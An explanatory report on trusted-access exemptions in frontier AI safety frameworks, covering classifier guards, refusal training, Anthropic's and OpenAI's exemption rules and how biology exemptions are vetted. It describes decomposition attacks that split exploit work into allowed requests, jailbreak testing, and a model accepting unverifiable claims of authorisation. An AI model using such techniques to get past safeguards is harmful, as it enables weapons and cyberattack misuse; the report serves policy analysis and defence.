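# Trusted-access exemptions in frontier AI safety frameworks, and how governments are vetted for them

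## What a trusted-access exemption is and which safeguards it lifts

A trusted-access exemption lets a vetted user work with an AI model after its developer has removed or loosened one or more of the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both grant such exemptions, mainly to biologists and people who defend computer systems. Professionals in these fields need some of the same knowledge for their ordinary work that attackers need, so safeguards strict enough to stop an attacker tend to hinder professionals too.

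The safeguards follow from frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests its models for and which protections it will then apply. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

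Nine of the twelve frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections once a model reaches them. In the version METR compared, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's equivalent for biology and chemistry depends on how much the model adds to what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Besides biological weapons, the frameworks most often cover the dangers of cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

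### Layers of misuse safeguards

Developers apply several safeguards to the same model, and an exemption seldom affects all of them. The innermost is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, so the tendency to refuse is part of the model itself.

A classifier guard is a separate model that reads prompts and answers in real time and blocks those in a forbidden category. Anthropic put such guards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established whether that model had crossed the weapons threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first described three types of use: prohibited, permissible but relevant to weapons, and clearly permissible. It then generated artificial prompts and answers of each type and trained the guards on them. Anthropic designed the guards to block long, many-step help with biological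 weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

The design has since become more complex. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company was screening all traffic for cyber misuse with a probe, a detector that works on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A trained classifier then checks whatever the probe flags, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. On most interfaces, when a request to Fable 5.1 is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

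Later review of logs catches some of what the guards miss. Since nobody is waiting for a reply, the developer can run slower and more accurate detectors over stored conversations, but by then the user already has the answer. This review requires the developer to keep logs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company keeps all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days for this purpose. The last layer is action against the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds all its users, reserves the right to warn a suspected violator or to throttle, suspend or terminate access. It adds that running into a block is not in itself a violation.

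### The dual-use problem

Refusal training and classifier guards judge a request by what the conversation contains, which for many requests is not enough to tell whether the user means harm. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs this information, but so does someone trying to alter a virus to evade antibodies. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a cybersecurity example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The code's owner would use the answer to repair the flaws, while an intruder with a stolen copy could falsely claim the code as their own and use the answer to exploit them.

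These requests are dual-use, so a system that sees only text will refuse some legitimate users and answer some attackers. Wybitul stresses that answering attackers enables decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a plainly harmful question into a series of innocuous ones. Testers at Trajectory Labs tried a similar approach on Fable 5.1. They spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known software flaws, and Anthropic reviewed the 11 candidate breaks they reported. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but better detection of forbidden text would not have prevented those ten, because each request was allowed.

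Wybitul proposes deciding what a user may see by verified identity as well as by content. The developer and experts in the field first divide sensitive knowledge into categories by risk and assign a check to each. In the paper's example, basic biology is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer, a classifier categorizes it and the system looks up whether the user holds the matching credential. If the user doesn't, the system refuses and names the required check, or, if the classifier is unsure, lets the answer through with extra logging and review. Identity services cost under $2 a user, so the proof-of-identity tier is cheap.

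For requests that the developer already refuses, Wybitul argues that verification can only help, since a legitimate user can either accept the refusal or prove who they are. Safety holds up as long as the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all adversaries. The argument depends on this condition, which Wybitul assumes without testing. Requiring verification for knowledge that models now give freely, however, places a new burden on honest users. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule demanding verification for every question on pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, based on a keyword search of topics in a million conversations on Anthropic's free and Pro plans. This consumer average is a poor guide to the effect on a virology laboratory, where the rule might affect most of a day's work.

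When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted most biology and chemistry requests to an older model and announced an exemption for a small number of researchers.

The serious weakness is that a passport or certificate establishes who is asking but not why, and Wybitul defines the missing context as both. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological requests models should refuse, recommends verified access for scientists under institutional oversight, but warns of shared credentials, spoofing, uneven oversight between institutions, and the difficulty of verifying intent. It would also withhold one class of content even from verified scientists, except those testing whether developers have filtered it out of the training data. Wybitul concedes that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, that some countries do not issue the relevant certificates, and that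 some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work needs.

Proposals from neighbouring fields try to narrow the gap by requiring applicants to provide more than their name. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on AI for cyber defenders, would require applicants for higher access to describe the intended use and the staff involved, and restrict the riskiest models to secured terminals. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would set restrictions according to the danger of the tool and the kind of access offered, on the view that a developer who serves a tool through its own interface can still oversee how people use it.

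### Three kinds of privileged access

"Trusted access" in company announcements covers three different arrangements, and they leave different safeguards standing.

In one type of exemption, the developer turns off or loosens a classifier guard for a particular customer without changing the model. Anthropic did this in 2025 for organisations it had vetted, but kept monitoring them and reserved the right to turn the guards back on. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ in the same way. They have identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Anthropic relaxes certain guards on Mythos for vetted users. A developer can also lift only some guards, as in the biology programme of June 2026, which was to lift the biology and chemistry guards but keep the cyber guards. Or it can loosen a guard only partly. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, selected institutions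 get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation.

With the guard gone, refusal training is the only layer left that can stop an answer before it reaches the user. Tests of Mythos 5.1 give some idea of how reliable that training is. The model refused malicious requests to coding agents at rates comparable to other recent Claude models, but Anthropic also found that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. This matters to an assessor because a customer could lie about having permission.

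A permissive model is a version that the developer has trained to refuse less in a given field. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), is less likely to refuse legitimate security work and can analyse compiled software without its source code. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is hardly more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5 and differs mainly in that it refuses less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same requests at different levels of access. The default GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw and offered defensive help, while GPT-5.5 with loosened guards wrote the exploit. GPT-5.5 with loosened guards declined to run it against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and broke into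 a test service. The published prompt contains no evidence that the user owned the target, so any assurance came from the vetting of the account.

Refusal training is the safeguard that OpenAI has weakened in GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI pairs the model with stronger verification, monitoring for misuse, limits on approved uses and account controls. It also lists activity that stays blocked for members of its programme, including credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems, but it gives no separate list for the permissive model. To restore the lost refusals, OpenAI would have to move the customer back to another model or retrain this one, whereas it could simply turn a guard back on.

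A restricted release limits who can use a model at all. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its leap in capability and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Restricting access is itself a safeguard, but outsiders can't infer from it which other safeguards are in place. In this case, according to *Section 3*, a third party's summary of the model's cyber safeguards, probes still sorted the partners' traffic by risk, but detections did not block anything. A restricted release can also overlap with a safeguard exemption. Only vetted organisations can use Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but the public can use the same underlying model with its safeguards on, as Fable 5.2, so Anthropic withholds only the configuration without those safeguards.

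Log review is the safeguard people most easily take for granted in all three arrangements. Anthropic requires data from Mythos models to be retained for 30 days by default, but eligible security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data may keep it for Mythos 5.2 until a substitute is ready. OpenAI has warned that it may limit permissive models where it cannot see how they are used.

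### Jailbreaks and usage-policy exceptions

A jailbreak is a technique by which a user defeats a model's safeguards without the developer's consent. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it lets the user interact with the model as though it had no safeguards. A broad exemption has much the same effect, but the developer has agreed to it, knows who holds it and can set its scope. An outside bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Someone who obtains an exempted account by fraud or theft doesn't need a jailbreak to get past the safeguards it lifts, so protection depends on controlling who can get and use the account rather than on how well those safeguards resist attack.

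A usage-policy exception, by contrast, changes the purposes for which a customer may use the model. Anthropic's Usage Policy allows contracts that adapt its restrictions to the mission and legal powers of certain government customers. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* gives the example of selected agencies that may use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Such a contract can leave every classifier guard running. Conversely, under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company adjusts the guards for security professionals, but its usage policy still binds them in full. A tester in that programme who attacks a system without its owner's permission breaks the rules even if no guard blocks the attack. News that an agency has obtained "an exception" could therefore refer to a change in either the guards or the permitted uses.

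### What an assessor has to establish

To judge an exemption, an assessor first needs to know which guard or trained refusals the developer lifts, in which field, and whether anything stays blocked for everyone. The assessor also needs to know who receives the exemption, because granting it to one named researcher creates far less exposure than granting it to everyone with a company login. It also matters what the checks before the grant can show. An identity check gives investigators a name to look for after an incident, and evidence about the work itself helps establish its purpose. Finally, the assessor needs to know what replaces the lifted safeguard, and whether the replacement can stop a harmful answer or only record it.

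Anthropic can narrow or end access to its cyber programme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The US government may also have the power to withdraw an exemption. In June 2026, days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both models on a directive from the US government.

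## What the frameworks require before a safeguard is lifted

Most frontier safety frameworks deal with exemptions in a sentence or two, because developers wrote them mainly for models that anyone can use. Anthropic's framework has the longest history of addressing exemptions. In 2023, Anthropic set conditions for giving vetted users access to dangerous capabilities. In 2024, it added a requirement to show that the controls replacing a lifted safeguard would protect as well as the safeguard had. Its February 2026 rewrite left out that requirement, and an assessor now has to rely mostly on what Anthropic reports about its own protections.

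### Tiered access in 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) allowed "tiered access", in limited cases, to models with capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm. This was one of the measures for ASL-3, the third of the AI safety levels the company used to grade its protections. Anthropic had to vet the users and be able to grant access safely and with sufficient oversight. The users needed a legitimate and beneficial purpose that could not be separated from the dangerous capability. The policy gives the example of cancer research that calls for potentially harmful biology, for which a small group of researchers might get access if their organisations committed to strong security and internal controls.

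The separability condition tests whether a laboratory needs the exemption. A laboratory that could do its work with the ordinary model would fail, however trustworthy its staff. Later versions of Anthropic's framework contain no such test, but an assessor might still want to apply one, since an unneeded exemption adds risk for no benefit.

For weaker models, Anthropic would consider turning off its misuse classifier only case by case, for extremely low-risk uses that actively involved its own staff. This rule was stricter in one respect than tiered access to the more dangerous models, which did not require Anthropic staff to take part. The company did promise to have inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models kept for at least 30 days, if necessary in the customer's own cloud account, with possible exceptions for low-risk uses.

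The 2023 text also did not explain how tiered access fitted with its testing requirement. Before any ASL-3 deployment, expert testers had to try, and fail, to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. A model with safeguards lifted for people who need dangerous knowledge could hardly pass that test.

### Criterion 6 of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard

Anthropic dealt with the problem in the next major version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October. According to the changelog, systems open to general users still had to pass intensive testing by experts, but for internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic would instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring. The changelog lists no change to this rule in the two revisions of 2025, the second of which was in force when Anthropic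 first put classifier guards on Claude Opus 4.

That revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), contains the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, seven criteria for protecting a model against persistent attempts at misuse. The first five cover threat mapping, layered defences, adversarial testing, quick repair of weaknesses and monitoring, and the seventh covers models that run in another company's environment. Criterion 6, "Trusted users", governs exemptions.

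Anthropic had to both establish criteria for when it could share a version of the model with reduced safeguards and "demonstrate that an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". A customer could therefore meet every criterion and still not qualify, if Anthropic could not show that its other controls made up for the reduced safeguards. The policy's examples of such controls are user vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response procedures. No single control was compulsory, as long as the combination Anthropic chose was sufficient.

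The wording does not specify what the replacement controls have to equal. The natural reading is that exempted access should resist misuse as well as ordinary access does, since resistance to misuse is the test for the whole standard. But Anthropic could measure that in two ways. It could ask whether each exempted account is no more likely than an ordinary one to provide help with a weapon, which is a hard test to pass once the safeguard is lifted. Or it could ask whether exempting, say, fifty laboratories makes it appreciably more likely that anyone gets such help. Exemptions for a few well-chosen customers could pass the second test even if each account would be far more dangerous than an ordinary one in the wrong hands. An assessor who reads that a developer has achieved equivalence should find out which comparison it made.

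Anthropic used similar language in the same policy for cases where it could not put a required protection in place immediately. It could then adopt interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the relevant ASL-3 standard. For deployed models, its examples were blocking answers, switching to a weaker model in a particular field and making automated monitoring more sensitive. The first two stop a harmful answer from reaching the user. Most of the controls suggested for trusted users identify, watch or record the person who receives the answer, so it is harder to show that they give the same assurance.

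Anthropic had to document in a Safeguards Report how it met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. They then shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The same two people had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. If Anthropic could not make its case, it had to restrict deployment of the model.

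Equivalent assurance was thus a condition of deployment, but Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the condition. It promised to commission an outside review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that criteria for trusted users existed, but was not responsible for judging whether they were strict enough.

Under the policy, Anthropic committed to publishing summaries of its Safeguards Reports, without sensitive details, when it deployed a model. It did not commit to publishing the criteria for trusted users or the names of exempted customers. In a footnote, Anthropic said that for limited deployments it would probably share evaluation details with a US government body instead of the public. If a US agency were the only customer for such a model, the public might learn little, and the body receiving the details would be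 part of the same government as the customer.

Criterion 7 required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the other criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. So a customer who used an exempted model through another company's cloud service would still need controls that satisfied criterion 6.

Anthropic also published a plan for carrying out the standard, which it described as non-binding. The plan dates from October 2024 and is preserved on the company's page of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Its four layers are, in order, access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and jailbreak detection. Anthropic would assess potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their use was. It called this vetting a "compensating control" for the safeguards it adjusted. The plan therefore supplied the criteria that the policy had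 left open. It also put more weight on vetting than criterion 6 did, which made vetting only one of several controls that together had to provide equivalent assurance.

### What survived the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the seven criteria with a table of planned protections, for two reasons. First, earlier versions had committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, so it separated what it planned to do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Second, it had come to see fixed lists of controls as too rigid for future models, and preferred to describe the kind of safety argument a developer should be able to make.

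Anthropic's policy now mentions trusted users only in a promise about models that cross its threshold for helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The same words appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Exemptions are now an established part of the protections, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to set criteria for granting them or to show that the replacement controls provide equivalent assurance.

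Two broader promises in the table also apply in part to exemptions. Anthropic may change the details of its protections but promises to keep them at least as robust over time. This would rule out exemptions so generous that they weakened the whole system. However, the promise is about how the company's protections change from one date to another, not how an exempted customer's protections differ from an ordinary customer's.

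The second promise concerns the result. Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a strong argument that their products will not make individual users or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Exempted customers are users too, so the argument should cover them. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, citing attackers who keep adapting.

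The old duty arguably survives indirectly for exemptions that existed in February 2026. Anthropic built its ASL-3 protections under criterion 6 and has promised not to weaken them, so whatever made those exemptions acceptable should still be in place. That promise gives much less assurance about a new kind of exemption or a new class of customer, because Anthropic never had to show equivalence for those. According to a note to the table, the column of company plans summarizes commitments made elsewhere, but Anthropic does not restate the equivalence rule anywhere else in version 3.4.

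### Disclosure in place of proof

The main accountability measure in version 3 is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. For each model covered, the company must describe the protections in force, discuss how effective they are, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic has to track noteworthy deviations from the practices it has described and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. Under version 2.2, the company had to make its case before deploying a model with reduced safeguards. Under version 3.4, it could loosen the terms of its exemptions first and explain the change months later, and it decides for itself which changes are noteworthy.

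An assessor may also find that the relevant passage has been redacted. Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to comply with national security restrictions or contracts with third parties. An exemption for a government customer could fall under the national security or contract grounds. Since July 2026, the company has had to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version, and it aims to give a brief reason for each.

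Outside review could fill part of the gap. Reviewers would receive a report with few or no redactions and publish their view of its reasoning and its redactions. But version 3.4 requires such a review only when a significantly redacted report covers a model able to automate AI research to a degree the policy defines, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Withholding details about exempted biologists would not by itself trigger a review. Inside the company, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

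*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) covers the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. These contractors were not customers with a trusted-access exemption, but the case is evidence that Anthropic will publish facts that embarrass it, and that a lapse can go on for many months before the public hears of it.

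### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other developers' 2025 frameworks contain less about exemptions. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so an assessor should check for a newer version before relying on any clause.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 treats trust as a safeguard in its own right. It describes three claims the company might make to show that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a model. OpenAI can claim that the model is robust, meaning that it refuses to help with such harm and withstands jailbreaks. It can claim that its monitoring will catch offenders before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Or it can claim "trust-based access", meaning that the people who get the model will not use it in ways that risk severe harm.

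OpenAI may cover each plausible route to harm with one or more of these claims, so trust can replace refusals. The company has to show that its safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimise the risk, but not that vetting protects as well as the refusals it replaces. This standard is absolute, whereas Anthropic's criterion 6 was relative, and either could be stricter. OpenAI could replace safeguards that were much stronger than necessary with weaker controls and still comply. But if the ordinary safeguards were barely adequate, a replacement that only matched them would leave no margin either.

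OpenAI's framework gives examples of suitable safeguards and tests but no fixed criteria for who counts as trusted. Staff make the case in a Safeguards Report, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI also commits to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, but this commitment need not cover the terms on which it exempts a particular customer.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 lists user verification among the measures that might protect a model with dangerous capabilities, along with safety training, monitoring and fixing jailbreaks. Before general release, the company has to write a safety case, a structured argument that its measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body has to approve it. The framework has no separate rule for customers who receive fewer safeguards.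 A safety case for the public version of a model would provide little evidence about a version without its filters, so an assessor should ask whether the company has written a separate one for that version.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) justifies restricting access on the grounds that fewer people can misuse a dangerous capability if the developer offers it only to vetted groups for vetted uses. This reasoning supports withholding a capability from the public more directly than it supports lifting safeguards for vetted users. Restricting access reduces the number of possible attackers but not the harm that one dishonest or careless user could do, and that harm grows if the developer also removes a filter. The paper therefore combines access restrictions with monitoring and with measures in the model itself.

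### xAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

xAI, the developer of Grok, does name governments. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the company describes making different functions available to different users, and gives the example of a future Grok whose full functionality only trusted parties, partners and government agencies could use. It does not set out how it would choose among them or what controls would apply afterwards. Since the passage is an illustration of what xAI might do, it gives no agency a right to access and commits the company to very little.

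Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 mentions phased release and access for trusted users as ways to introduce a model with new or advanced capabilities. This restricts the release rather than giving trusted users a lasting exemption from safeguards.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, is stricter about access. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios the company had identified, Meta would not release it, and would limit access to a core research team until it had reduced the risk. The framework describes no outside customers who could use the model in the meantime. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published the same month, focuses on protections built into or around the model, such as safety training and content filters, and has no developed scheme for trusted users.

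### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, lists staged access as a possible safety measure. A developer might at first give access only to vetted users, through its own interface, and widen access as it learns from monitoring.

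As in Microsoft's framework, vetting here limits access to a model that the public cannot yet use. The code does not describe vetting as a reason to remove another safeguard, and it has no equivalence rule for that case. It does require developers to choose measures that are appropriate to the risk and robust under adversarial pressure, and to describe them in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The AI Office can therefore examine an exemption in more detail than the public can, if the developer includes it in the report.

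### The clauses compared

| Framework | Criteria for trusted users | Test for replacement controls | Publication | Governments as customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Vetting, legitimate purpose, need, oversight | Safe access with sufficient oversight | Evaluation results where possible | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Company must set them | Equivalent assurance | Summary of Safeguards Report | Not mentioned |
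| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None stated | None specific to exemptions | Risk Report, with redactions | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | None fixed | Whole set of safeguards must sufficiently minimise risk | Reasoning for major deployments | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | None stated | Safety case for the deployment | Nothing specific to exemptions | Not mentioned |
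| xAI (August 2025) | None stated | None stated | Nothing specific to exemptions | Named as possible recipients of full functionality |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | None stated | None specific to exemptions | Nothing specific to exemptions | Not mentioned |
| Meta (February 2025) | No scheme for outside users | Not applicable | Nothing specific to exemptions | Not mentioned |
| Amazon (February 2025) | No developed scheme | None specific to exemptions | Nothing specific to exemptions | Not mentioned |
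| EU Code of Practice (2025) | None stated | Measures must be appropriate and robust | Report to the AI Office | Not mentioned |

### Silence about governments

A government agency has no special route to an exemption under a framework that does not mention governments as customers. The clearest example is version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, under which the company would have had to show equivalent assurance for a defence ministry just as for a vaccine manufacturer. An agency's legal powers or its own security rules might have helped to show this, but only as evidence about the controls.

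None of these developers excludes government bodies from its trusted users, and an agency with a good biosecurity laboratory might meet any reasonable criteria more easily than a start-up would.

Nor does it show that a developer has made no special arrangements. Anthropic's exceptions for government customers, for instance, come under its separate Usage Policy, and it handles some legal duties, such as those under California's AI safety law SB 53, in compliance frameworks outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to review major contracts, presumably including large government ones, for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the review is internal.

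Anthropic does treat states as a possible source of danger in version 3.4. For models that can automate research in fields such as weapons development, it recommends that developers show that no team of users, expressly including those backed by the most powerful states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

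## How Anthropic exempts customers from its biology classifiers

A company whose scientists are repeatedly blocked by Claude's biology classifiers can ask Anthropic for an exemption. Anthropic introduced the exemption process in May 2025, along with the classifiers, to meet the trusted-user criterion in its framework. Its staff vet each applicant manually, and those who pass can use the model with some or all of the blocking removed. The published account describes the main steps and includes a few numbers, but has little detail on how Anthropic decides.

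### What the guards block

The classifiers are meant to stop sustained help with biological weapons. In one of Anthropic's own trials, reported in February 2026, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with internet access but no Claude model scored 25% on the graders' rubric, while those with an unsafeguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. All of them still made critical errors. An exempted customer gets less help than the second group had, because the model's refusal training stays in place.

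Before releasing its biology classifiers, Anthropic ran them on two sets of test questions, WMDP and VCT, to see how much of the field they covered. It counted an item as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's answer. They blocked 64.6% of WMDP items and 72.3% of VCT items, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. They serve as a proxy for questions too dangerous to publish. VCT, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of virology questions that use images. Human experts average 22.1% on it, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. VCT also excludes clearly hazardous material.

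Anthropic did not expect the guards to block everything in either test, since neither contains the questions it most wanted to stop, so the results do not mean that about a third of dangerous requests got through. The guards blocked 100% of questions from its internal trial about planning an attack, and 99.7% of some 10,000 test prompts that Anthropic made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful questions. Automated tests of this kind show how well the guards block known techniques, but human testers did find a small number of jailbreaks that worked.

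For a virologist, the VCT result has a different meaning. Someone whose daily questions resembled the test would have found most of them blocked.

### What blocking costs biologists

In 2025 Anthropic expected false positives, harmless requests that its classifiers block by mistake, to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Its Safeguards Report gives false-positive rates only for an experiment in repairing the classifiers after an attack. Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, and the share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the retrained classifier also blocked 21.5% of the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 17.9%.

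The extra protection thus wrongly flagged about one more harmless question in every 28. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless biology would probably reduce these errors. The rates come from an experimental classifier, so a laboratory can't use them to predict how often the safeguards on a released model will interrupt its work.

The burden on legitimate users rose sharply in June 2026 with the much broader biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had found that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so it released the model for other uses while it refined the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the first large correction, made that August. The company rewrote the rules that define forbidden content and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, these changes cut the number of biology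 requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology benefited most.

Professional biologists gained much less, because Anthropic deliberately blocks much of their work. Fable 5 still routed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. Medical research can involve pathogens and toxins. A team making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. A more accurate classifier would still stop such requests, because they fall inside the category Anthropic wants to block.

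These researchers can use a weaker model or ask for an exemption. In February 2026 the weaker models included Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic did not consider capable enough to need the stronger protections.

Anthropic argued in 2025 that people would have limited reason to look for jailbreaks, partly because anyone with a legitimate need could apply for an exception. This argument holds only if honest applicants can expect a reasonably quick and fair decision.

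### From application to exemption

A customer applies for an exemption when the classifiers obstruct a legitimate business need. Anthropic then checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security measures, and has complied with the usage policy in the past. When Anthropic described these checks in May 2025, it offered exemptions only to organisations with which it had an established relationship.

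The first check should catch a front company, but not a dishonest employee of a real one. The security check reduces the chance that an outsider takes over an exempted account. A clean record shows that the customer did not keep trying to get past the classifiers, but it is weak evidence of how its staff would behave without them, because the customer built that record while the classifiers were on. Requiring a record also makes it hard for a new biotechnology firm to qualify, even if it has good reasons for wanting an exemption.

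A customer that passes receives what Anthropic calls a targeted exemption from certain classifier actions. The usage policy and Anthropic's monitoring still apply. Anthropic's access controls are the same whether the customer uses Claude directly or through another company's cloud service.

Anthropic can turn the classifiers back on for an exempted customer if it identifies potential misuse or use outside the agreed scope. It doesn't have to prove misuse first, which matters because waiting for proof in biology could be disastrous. A research project that relies on the exemption could therefore lose it at short notice over a misunderstanding.

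### The changes of November 2025

Six months after the launch, Anthropic changed the procedure in two ways. The first change, dated 19 November 2025, was that Anthropic could no longer exempt a whole large organisation at once. It now exempts only individual employees who "demonstrably require" access, though it still reviews the organisation's security as a whole.

The old rule exempted everyone at a company. A drug company may have good reasons to ask about viral proteins, but its accountants do not, and an accountant's login was as useful to a thief as a virologist's. Individual exemptions also let Anthropic turn the classifiers back on for one person without stopping a whole laboratory's work.

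Anthropic has not published how an employee shows a need or how large an organisation must be for the rule to apply. Because Anthropic still reviews the organisation rather than each employee, it may well rely on the customer to say which staff qualify. The quality of the selection would then depend on a manager who wants the research to go ahead.

In the second change, Anthropic began assessing whether an applicant's activities or intended use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. The three original checks did not cover this. A contract laboratory could be registered, secure and compliant, and still earn its revenue by altering viruses in ways that could cause a pandemic if one escaped. Under the earlier procedure, its business need would even have counted in its favour.

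This test comes closer than the others to assessing purpose, which identity checks do not establish. It is still a judgement about an organisation and its plans, and a scientist with a good project can misuse the access granted for it. Anthropic redacted part of its description of the new criteria and all of another item in the same list of changes to its protections. That item may or may not concern exemptions.

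### How many people hold exemptions

According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, one major life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 private exemptions. The other exemptions covered a few hundred people in total, not counting exemptions on a separate product for government users with security clearances.

If the company used its full allowance, it would hold well over 90% of all private exemptions. Whether the scheme worked would then depend mainly on how this one customer chose and supervised its staff. Anthropic did not name the company, say how many of the 10,000 exemptions it was using, or explain how such a high limit fits with the rule that each person must demonstrably need access. A large drugmaker could have that many scientists, but few would work on anything the classifiers block. The limit may be that high so the company can add people without applying again.

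The August 2026 Risk Report showed that February's figures had left out contractors whose chats ran without the biology classifiers. This group, which numbered around 50,000 according to Constantin, was larger than the one February's figures had counted.

Anthropic has also added ways to apply since February. In July 2026, when it invited applications for grants in rare-disease research, it said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions, which opened a possible route for small non-profit groups as well as large companies. In late August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, set up with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its more capable Mythos models.

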